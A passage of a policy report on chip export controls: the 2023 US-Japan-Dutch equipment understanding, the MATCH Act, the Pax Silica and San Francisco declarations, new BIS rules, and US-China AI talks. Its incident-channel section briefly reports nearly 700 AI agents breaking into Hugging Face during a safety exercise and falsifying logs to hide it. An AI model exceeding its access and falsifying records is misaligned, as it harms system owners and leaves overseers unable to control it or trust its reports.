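Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023, but none of the governments published a text. Japan announced in March that it would require licences for 23 types of equipment, and its rules took effect on 23 July. The first Dutch rules followed on 1 September and covered ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch government added two older immersion models in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

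| Step | Date | Months after the US controls | Months after the understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls | 7 October 2022 | 0 | – |
| Three-country understanding | 27 January 2023 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Japanese rules take effect | 23 July 2023 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| First Dutch rules take effect | 1 September 2023 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Dutch rules cover two older lithography models | 7 September 2024 | 23.0 | 19.3 |
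| Dutch rules cover more measuring and inspection tools | 1 April 2025 | 29.8 | 26.1 |

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal 3.7 months after the US controls. Japan's rules came into force 9.5 months after the US controls, and the Dutch rules after 10.8 months. The US time to force is counted as zero because its rules came before the deal.

October 2022 is a convenient starting date, but others are reasonable too, because the talks were confidential and nobody outside can date the first session. Newspapers reported in July 2022 that American officials were asking the Dutch to stop selling some DUV machines. Counting from then, the deal took about seven months and the Dutch rules took about fourteen to come into force. Counting from the EUV dispute of 2018, the deal took more than four years, although for much of that period the Americans were not asking for a general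 agreement.

### Why the deal was quick

Only three countries took part in the talks, and each was essential because it had an important toolmaker. The talks took 16 weeks, less than a seventh of the 28-month average that Moser and Rose found for trade deals. The small number of parties probably explains some of the difference. Few companies were affected, too, so each government could consult its industry in a few meetings.

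None of the three countries needed a new law. Japan and the Netherlands already licensed exports of sensitive goods, and their ministers could add machines to the list of controlled goods by regulation. The Dutch government had also been refusing to let EUV machines go to China since 2019, so it was extending an existing policy.

American leverage also mattered, because ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on American parts, software or know-how, and the Dutch and Japanese governments knew that Washington might use the foreign direct product rule if they refused. The American controls also gave the talks a starting text, as US drafts had for the missile and nuclear regimes, so the two governments mostly had to decide how much of an existing policy to adopt.

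Another reason the understanding came quickly is that it required less than the Americans wanted. Each government could decide for itself what to list and how strictly to judge license applications. Similarly, the nuclear suppliers of 1975 agreed on guidelines within months by leaving out full-scope safeguards.

### What it left out

With no joint text, each country wrote its own rules. All three list types of machine, but the American rules also restrict the supply of any item to particular factories and companies. A less advanced tool that is on no list may therefore be legal to sell to a Chinese factory from Japan but illegal to sell from the United States.

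The countries differ most over servicing. Chipmaking machines need constant attention, so manufacturers keep staff at their customers' factories to calibrate them, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, even machines the companies can no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron service lithography, deposition and etching tools in factories known to make advanced chips, which the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do. Servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

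Chinese manufacturers also kept buying DUV machines, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. According to IO+, more than 300 are now running in Chinese factories. Some of these are models that no government restricted. But Chinese companies also had months of warning before each new rule, and more time to stock up before each extension of the Dutch list.

If the measure is time to working controls, the agreement is not yet complete. The servicing gap that opened with the American controls in October 2022 was still there in December 2026, 50 months later.

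### Rewards for matching, and one case of pressure

In October 2023 BIS claimed the power to license exports of two ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to certain advanced Chinese factories. The first Dutch rules had left both models out. In September 2024 the Dutch government added them to its own list, and ASML told shareholders that the licensing would move from Washington to The Hague. Alignment on these two models took about 11 months.

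That same month BIS gave other governments an ongoing incentive to match its controls. It began requiring a licence to export certain advanced chipmaking tools, quantum computers and related technology to every country, including allies. It then made an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries with equivalent rules. Countries qualify item by item, so once BIS accepts that a government controls a particular tool as the United States does, American suppliers can ship that tool there without a licence.

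This lets countries align without a treaty, joint text or meeting. Each adopts a control when it is ready, so one slow country does not hold up the others, as it can in the Wassenaar Arrangement. But the exception only rewards a government for listing an item. It has little influence on how that government treats applications from Chinese buyers, and it does not cover servicing.

BIS offered a larger reward in December 2024, when it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. The process then stalled. ChinaTalk notes that BIS tightened its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024 but has not substantially updated the equipment controls since. Japan and the Netherlands had less reason to tighten their controls while the United States was not tightening its own, and some members of Congress decided not to wait for the administration.

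### How the MATCH Act would work

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline for the allies to align their controls, which so far match only in part. A bipartisan group led by Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced it on 2 April 2026, with a companion bill in the House of Representatives. It would ban sales to China of the most important chipmaking tools that China cannot make itself, and sales of nearly all equipment to factories owned by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. American officials would have to start talks at once to persuade supplier countries to adopt controls with the same practical effect.

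The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the version a House committee took up, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), set different deadlines. The table lists them in days after the bill becomes law.

| Step | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify the machines and factories covered | Day 60 | Day 90 |
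| Officials report to Congress on the talks | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Officials certify whether allies have matched | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Latest date if officials use the one-time extension | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| The law expires | No date | After five years |

If an ally has not matched US controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend them to that country's equipment, either directly through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American parts inside it. Under the Senate bill, officials would first have to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. An official who wanted to avoid a clash could perhaps use that condition to delay. The House version has no such condition, and it names removing allies' existing exemptions, their reward in December 2024, as one way to apply pressure.

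According to Amuse on X, the version that senators proposed for this year's defence bill keeps the 150-day deadline and the possible 90-day extension. Experience since 2022 suggests that this is very tight. The bill's test is whether an ally has implemented the controls, so an agreement in principle would not be enough. After the 2023 understanding, Japan took 177 days to put its rules into force and the Netherlands took 217. At that pace, both would miss a 150-day deadline even if they agreed to everything on the first day. They might also not see the full list of machines until day 60, which would leave only 90 days to change their rules.

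The extension would give them 240 days, enough to match the pace of 2023 if they agreed on the substance within about three weeks. Officials could grant it only if the ally was already taking concrete, verifiable steps towards equivalent controls. If the president signed the law at the end of December 2026, the original deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended one near the end of August.

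The law could also involve more than three countries. Both versions define an allied supplier country as any friendly country that makes the covered equipment, which includes components. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, relaying Politico's reporting, mentions the German companies Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, and Trumpf, which makes lasers. If American officials decided that such parts were covered, Germany would have to match the controls too.

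### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that the present arrangement hurts American companies without stopping China. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) says that allied companies fill orders that American companies must refuse, and that Chinese buyers use subsidiaries and front companies to get around rules aimed at named firms. It quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. The importance of this trade also shows why the two governments have been slow to give up more of it.

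Supporters say the deadline would help the diplomats. The bill calls an agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and asks officials to consider positive incentives. One supporter, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, accuses foreign suppliers of stalling, and a deadline would leave them less to gain from it. The sponsors would also benefit because the law would stop future American presidents from trading the equipment controls away in a deal with China.

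They expect the servicing rules to have the largest effect. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without the manufacturers' help. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, hired locally, and could go on doing the work for someone else. Spare parts would be harder to replace. DUV machines use up their lasers, for example, and these usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. China's Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. A servicing ban would probably lower the output of Chinese factories, but nobody has shown by how much.

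### The Dutch objections

Dutch ministers object mainly to the principle. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Prime minister Rob Jetten said a week later that it was fundamentally wrong for Washington to be able to intervene in foreign companies. He also called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. That remark refers in part to the 2023 bargain. In the Dutch view, the Netherlands kept its side and now faces a demand for more.

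The European Commission has taken the same position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls rather than have them imposed.

The other objection is that the law would speed up Chinese toolmaking. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made this argument in October (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has a financial interest in the argument, since it expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

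The argument is stronger for some tools than for others. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, so losing Tokyo Electron's products might mainly send more customers to Chinese rivals. For lithography, however, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume production. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, answers that Beijing will build its own industry and push ASML out whatever the Dutch do. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, but the evidence so far does not show how much sooner Chinese companies would succeed if they could not buy foreign machines.

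Dutch companies could also face conflicting American and Chinese laws. China adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing machines on American orders, it might be breaking Chinese rules, and China could also restrict raw material exports to Europe.

### How the bill reached the defence package

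Congress passes a law each year to authorise military spending, and members often attach other bills to it because it nearly always passes. The House approved its version of this year's law in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 12 November, three House committee chairmen called for the final version to include the MATCH Act.

On Thursday 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed to give it, the journalist Eastland reported. The AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips, are to go into the same package. The sponsors made one concession to the toolmakers, allowing them to service restricted machines with American permission.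 The earlier text would have barred them from servicing those machines at all.

That concession may be worth little, because under the Senate's original bill officials would have a policy of denying such licences. If the final text keeps that policy, a licence requirement is close to a ban. If officials judge each case on its merits, much of the service business could survive. The Dutch government rejected the compromise the next day, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Sjoerdsma said the government still wanted to stop the bill and, if it passed, would look at ways to oppose its application.

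Both chambers still have to pass the defence package, and the president has to sign it. Jetten intends to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but he may not make much progress. European officials who complained to the White House heard that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. Ricketts has ruled out changes to protect European industry.

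A scandal at Nvidia helped the sponsors. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that removed an earlier chip bill from the defence package. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days. Eastland reports that he had admitted to affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese spy whose Singapore-based company was under investigation for violating US export controls. On the day Scott gave his consent, senators questioned Huang on television about Nvidia's compliance with those controls, and Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew of chips diverted to China.

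The affair probably mattered more for the chip bills than for the MATCH Act. ASML was not involved, and the MATCH Act already had strong support, having passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 36 to 8 in April. But the bills were moving through Congress together, and the company best able to get them removed had lost much of its influence just when lobbyists usually win their last changes. A domestic scandal that has nothing to do with the other parties can therefore affect an agreement's timing.

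### Does a deadline speed agreement or replace it?

Fearon's account of the trade rounds suggests that deadlines work only when negotiators cannot easily move them. The negotiators could not easily move the MATCH Act's deadline. The Act allows one extension, with conditions, so its deadline is closer to the Kennedy Round's, which held, than to the Uruguay Round's, which Congress extended.

The resemblance is limited, though, because every government stood to lose the deal when the Kennedy Round's deadline arrived, so all of them had a reason to make concessions. If the MATCH Act's deadline passes, the United States gets the controls it wants by other means, so the pressure falls almost entirely on the allies. They also have little left to bargain over, because their rules must have the same practical effect as the American ones. The House version forbids officials from using the extension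 to accept anything weaker. An ally can choose whether its own officials or American ones issue the refusals, and it may win some incentives for cooperating, but it cannot offer stricter controls on sales in exchange for looser ones on servicing.

The newsletter Amuse on X makes a similar argument from the American side, that a new statute would weaken the president's bargaining position by removing choices. Current law directs him to seek allied controls "to the extent possible", which lets him accept a partial deal in return for something else. A negotiator who cannot give way is sometimes harder to resist, but a statute would still reduce the number of deals that both sides could accept.

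The threat also has to be believable. ChinaTalk expects the present administration to do no more than the minimum to enforce the law, and the White House's reported answer to the Europeans suggests the same. European governments hoped for months that Trump's flexible attitude to chip exports would stop the bill, and some may now hope it will weaken the law's effect. A government that expects weak enforcement has a reason to let the deadline pass. Dutch ministers have also made public promises that will be embarrassing to break within five months.

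The dispute over the two older ASML models is the best evidence that pressure can lead to alignment. The Dutch took about 11 months to replace the American control on them with one of their own. The MATCH Act is broader, covering every immersion machine, the servicing of those already sold, and five of ASML's potential customers by name. Dutch objections to it have also been louder.

The law would probably bring controls into force sooner, because either the allies would match the American controls within 150 to 240 days or the United States would begin imposing its own. Its effect on how soon the controls would work is less certain, because the American government cannot inspect a Dutch or Japanese company's service visits in China as easily as the company's own government can. If the Dutch government opposed the controls, the United States would have to enforce them for as long as they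 lasted. Jetten has declined to say whether he would use ASML's position as leverage, but American chipmakers cannot do without its machines either.

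## How fast have the wider AI supply-chain pacts moved, and what do they bind members to?

While the United States was pressing Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment, it was also recruiting a much larger group of countries to Pax Silica, a pact on AI supply chains. The pact grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, and ten of its members signed a further declaration in November 2026. That is quick compared with trade or arms control negotiations. But neither text requires members to refuse any sale, and the United States unilaterally wrote the newest chip controls that affect them.

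### From seven signatories to 25

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. The American think tank ITIF (2026) describes it as an effort to strengthen cooperation on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the summit but did not initially sign.

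The founding text is a statement of aims in which the signatories say what they believe, seek and support, according to the Lithuanian government's published copy. They want stable supplies for the AI industry and a joint response to unfair practices such as overproduction and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). The State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and did not mean to isolate any one country (VOA, 2026).

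India signed the Pax Silica on 20 February 2026. Bhandari (2026) wrote in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that its accession was not entirely unforeseen but came sooner than expected. According to Mint, ten more signatories followed at a second summit in June: the European Union and three of its members (the Netherlands, Germany and Greece), five Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina) and Kazakhstan. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

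The EU's accession shows that countries could join Pax Silica quickly because its declaration is not legally binding. Several member states had moved ahead on their own, which put pressure on Brussels to follow. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that France and several other governments asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom over export controls. The European Commission consulted the State Department and confirmed that the declaration had no legal force. The member states' ambassadors authorised the signature in early June, and the Commission signed later that month. A text with legal duties would have been much harder to approve in a few weeks. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the lack of a European Parliament debate or a published impact assessment. France had also held out for promises before it joined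 the nuclear suppliers in 1975.

Signing a finished text is also much easier than bargaining over one. If the members tried to negotiate binding controls together, the size of the group would start to matter. Moser and Rose estimate that, other things being equal, trade talks among ten parties are about 46 percent as likely to conclude in a given month as talks among three, and talks among 25 parties are about 26 percent as likely. There are good reasons to include many countries in a pact on minerals, ports and data centres, but an agreement on advanced chips does not need most of them.

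### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Mint, relaying the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. As of early December, there were no public reports that any of them had signed.

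Of the five places whose companies hold the main chokepoints in chip production, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands are not among the ten signatories. The Dutch absence matters most. The Dutch government was fighting the MATCH Act in the same weeks, but there is no public evidence that the dispute delayed its signature.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's release with the full text. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a footnote explains that some participants use the term to mean artificial intelligence. After the preamble, the signatories do four things.

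- They define **sensitive technologies**. These are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them, if losing them to hostile actors would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The definition also covers technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' security.
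- They define **critical infrastructure**, meaning the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains rely on, such as ports, communications networks, energy supplies and logistics platforms, if disruption, hostile control or a data leak would do significant harm.
- They affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor".
- They resolve to set up working groups. The State Department's release names five proposed topics: pro-innovation policy frameworks, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and AI security and resilience.

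The wording is weaker than VOA's description, which says the signatories agreed to work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies. Theft and illicit transfer appear in the definition of sensitive technologies, as harms that make a technology worth protecting. The closest thing to a duty is a preamble clause that reaffirms the importance of cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". Each government therefore keeps its own policy and agrees that it is important to help the others enforce theirs.

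### What the declaration leaves out

The declaration has no control list. Mint, again relaying the Financial Times, reported that the signatories had agreed to build a joint list of critical technologies and supply chains that need more protection from China's influence, but the published text does not mention one. The working groups may draw it up later, or officials may have reached an understanding in private, as they did on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

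Without a list of covered technologies, customs officers can't tell which goods to control. Nvidia's H200 chip presumably counts as a sensitive technology, but a data centre's cooling pump might too, because the definition includes components and inputs. The definition also has no performance threshold, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same chip without either breaking its commitments. The Wassenaar Arrangement does have a common technical list, though updating it has been difficult.

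The signatories also do not promise to require licences, refuse particular buyers or tell each other when they have refused one. The declaration does not name China or any other destination. It sets no deadline for the working groups, provides no way to check whether a member is protecting anything, and does not require governments to change their laws.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States can also skip negotiation and write rules that bind foreign buyers directly. The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It sorted countries into tiers, capped the number of advanced chips that many of them could buy, and added controls on the weights of some closed AI models (the secret numbers that determine how a model behaves). Exporters needed a licence or an exception to ship advanced chips anywhere.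 According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the framework was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers that accepted security conditions.

According to Hogan Lovells (2025), the framework took effect on 13 January 2025, and exporters were due to comply with most of it from 15 May. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The United States did not need other countries' agreement to issue the framework, but objections from countries it had not consulted helped to end it.

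BIS left the framework in place, unenforced, for another 18 months before formally rescinding it in November 2026. During that time, exporters were unsure which of its provisions still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement left an opening for shipments to Chinese companies' operations outside China, and that nobody knows how many chips were shipped this way. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences for such sales, because that requirement predated the framework.

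Acting alone is not always quick. The administration took 18 months to replace a rule it had abandoned, longer than Pax Silica took to get from its founding summit to San Francisco.

### The November 2026 rule

The announcement of the replacement rule (BIS, 2026) is dated 15 November, the day the San Francisco Declaration was signed, and the rule took effect four days later. BIS did not have to consult the public first because it issued the rule as "interim final", and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

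Until then, American controls had mostly covered chip shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell processors could rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the best-known case, Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. Megaspeed operates Malaysian data centres and spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years. It denies diverting any to China.

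Part of the rule requires a licence for foreign data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies, except for chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The requirement also applies after a sale, so a data centre that bought its chips for a Brazilian bank would need permission before renting a large amount of their computing power to a Chinese developer.

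The other main part requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. The US commerce secretary found that all five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The requirement does not apply if the final user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor cannot.

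American export rules affect two other signatories of the declaration, the UAE and Israel. Holland & Knight notes that exports to the UAE need a licence unless the transaction involves only companies Washington has approved in advance. It adds that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for a status that would spare the factories making their chips a licence requirement, although designers that already have a separate American approval are exempt.

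BIS can add more countries to the list of destinations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The Information had earlier reported that Norway and South Africa would be on the list, but the rule BIS issued did not include them. Whether anyone lobbied for their removal is not public.

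### What Singapore's signature was worth

Singapore signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology on the day BIS announced that chips sent there needed closer control. The two acts do not conflict legally, because the declaration leaves each member's policies alone and the United States gave up no right to restrict exports to a fellow signatory. Singapore received no exemption for signing or for being a founding member of Pax Silica, whereas Japan and the Netherlands received one in December 2024, when they had their own equipment controls. So far, the United States has used its export rules to reward governments for adopting controls, but has given nothing comparable for a political commitment to the same general aim.

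BIS's finding also suggests that American officials do not expect the declaration to stop diversion soon. But the officials may not have coordinated much, since the State Department organised the signing, while BIS attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Each department may simply have finished its own project that weekend.

The rule could still help in a negotiation, because it gives Singapore a reason to license re-exports itself and inspect its data centres, and Washington could offer to lift the licence requirement in return. The Dutch took 11 months to replace the American control on two older ASML machines with their own. At that pace, Singapore's rules would arrive around October 2027, though that may be optimistic, since the Dutch only had to add them to an existing list. Malaysia, which did not sign in San Francisco, has already taken a small step.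 Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### The pacts and the rules on the three clocks

Times in the table run from the founding summit for the two declarations, from the American controls of October 2022 for the equipment understanding, and from announcement or issue for the two American rules.

| Measure | Parties | Time to deal | Time to force | Time to working controls |
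|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 7, later 25 | Signed at the first summit | No legal duties | No controls to measure |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | 11 months | No legal duties | No controls to measure |
| Equipment understanding of 2023 | 3 | 3.7 months | 10.8 months | Incomplete after 50 months |
| AI Diffusion Framework | United States | No deal needed | In force when issued, compliance due 4 months later | Never enforced |
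| November 2026 rule | United States | No deal needed | 4 days | Too early to judge |

The declarations probably took longer than the figures show, since governments must have discussed the founding text before the summit and nobody has published when they began. More importantly, the two right-hand columns show that the costly questions (which chips, which buyers, whose companies lose sales) are still open, so the 11 months cannot serve as an estimate of how long a supplier agreement on chips would take. The unpublished equipment understanding of 2023 led to binding rules within eight months, while Pax Silica's two published texts have not yet led to a common control.

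The November rule will also be hard to enforce quickly. An exporter must get evidence from a foreign data centre about who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Much of the checking therefore falls to companies that would rather make the sale. Local governments could inspect the data centres and their records more easily than BIS can, so the US has a practical reason to want an agreement with Singapore or Malaysia even after controlling exports to them unilaterally.

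### A first stage or a substitute?

Supporters present the San Francisco Declaration as a first step toward firmer commitments. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, said it would "chart the course for our next steps", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The preamble describes a shared understanding of basic concepts as the foundation for the working groups. That order makes sense, because governments that disagree about what counts as sensitive will not agree on a control list. Several older export-control regimes also began with informal or incomplete agreements, but their founders soon had agreed lists or existing national controls to apply. The San Francisco signatories have a definition and a plan for working groups.

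Governments may instead sign declarations to show unity without taking on controls. Several facts about Pax Silica fit this explanation. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said then that governments should not approach AI mainly as something to restrict, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Two of the five proposed working groups are about promoting AI. The EU joined after the Commission confirmed that the text was not binding. China still objected to what it called closed, exclusive groupings, so members have faced some diplomatic friction without getting a control in return.

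For chip exports, the evidence so far fits the second account better. In November, Washington wrote a restriction itself and applied it to members. Pax Silica may do more for mineral supplies, ports and investment, where governments mostly need to coordinate spending and have fewer sales to give up.

The working groups will provide a fairer test of whether the declaration was a first stage. A list with technical thresholds would be strong evidence that it was, and so would a new licensing law in Singapore or the UAE that earned the country relief from the American rule. The Dutch signature would be weaker evidence, because the Netherlands has already signed one Pax Silica text while opposing American demands on ASML.

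## How far have the United States and China got on AI and chips?

An agreement on mutual limits would need China, which is not part of Pax Silica. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in 2024, and the two countries' presidents met three times in 2026. These meetings have led to a shared position on nuclear weapons, a plan for warning each other about AI accidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions, but not to any limits on chips or compute.

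### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint text. Six months later the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy commitment to make because it was already American policy. It has remained only a principle, and in May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was still proposing that the two governments work out detailed rules for applying it, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. The newsletter describes the period after the 2024 talks as a two-year freeze.

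The freeze began to end when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors could start within four to eight weeks. They started after 18 weeks, on 20 September, when Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI and trade in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Geneva meeting had taken place 28 months earlier, and officials were in effect starting again.

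After the Washington summit that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, connects the channel to a near-miss that CNN reported on 18 September. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot, which wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. Neither government has linked the two. Researchers had been designing such a channel for months, so the news may only have added urgency.

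The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account reported Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentioned no military limits. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

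| Meeting | Result on AI | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks | No joint text | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' published accounts | No detailed rules |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to open a dialogue | Chinese announcement and Bessent's remarks | First session after 18 weeks |
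| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel and further talks | Both governments' published accounts | Channel not yet shown to be working after six weeks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's interview | No rules or means of checking |

Officials had expected the next AI dialogue around the time of the Shenzhen summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date of the dialogue as 27 November. No account of the session seems to have appeared by early December.

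Trade talks between the two countries have moved no faster than their AI talks. The presidents agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and it first met six months later, on 13 November. Its working group on agriculture first met on 23 and 24 November. The two sides have still not said when they will cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. Officials therefore take roughly four to six months to hold a first meeting after a promise made at a summit.

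### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is meant to let each government warn the other when an AI system does something dangerous. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, getting unauthorised access to computers in either country. In a similar case in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

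Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and assign technical staff to the work. Most of this has not happened. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. Beijing has far more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

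According to Huxiu, the two sides also disagree about who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and Beijing does not want Washington to set that threshold alone. Negotiators would have the same argument over a compute limit, with much more at stake.

On 10 November, more than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue but did not say whether the channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). That is not yet a bad sign, because even the convention on nuclear accident warnings took five months after Chernobyl, with the IAEA's help. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram still considered a light notification system relatively achievable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more cautious,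 arguing that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process."

### Chips stay off the agenda

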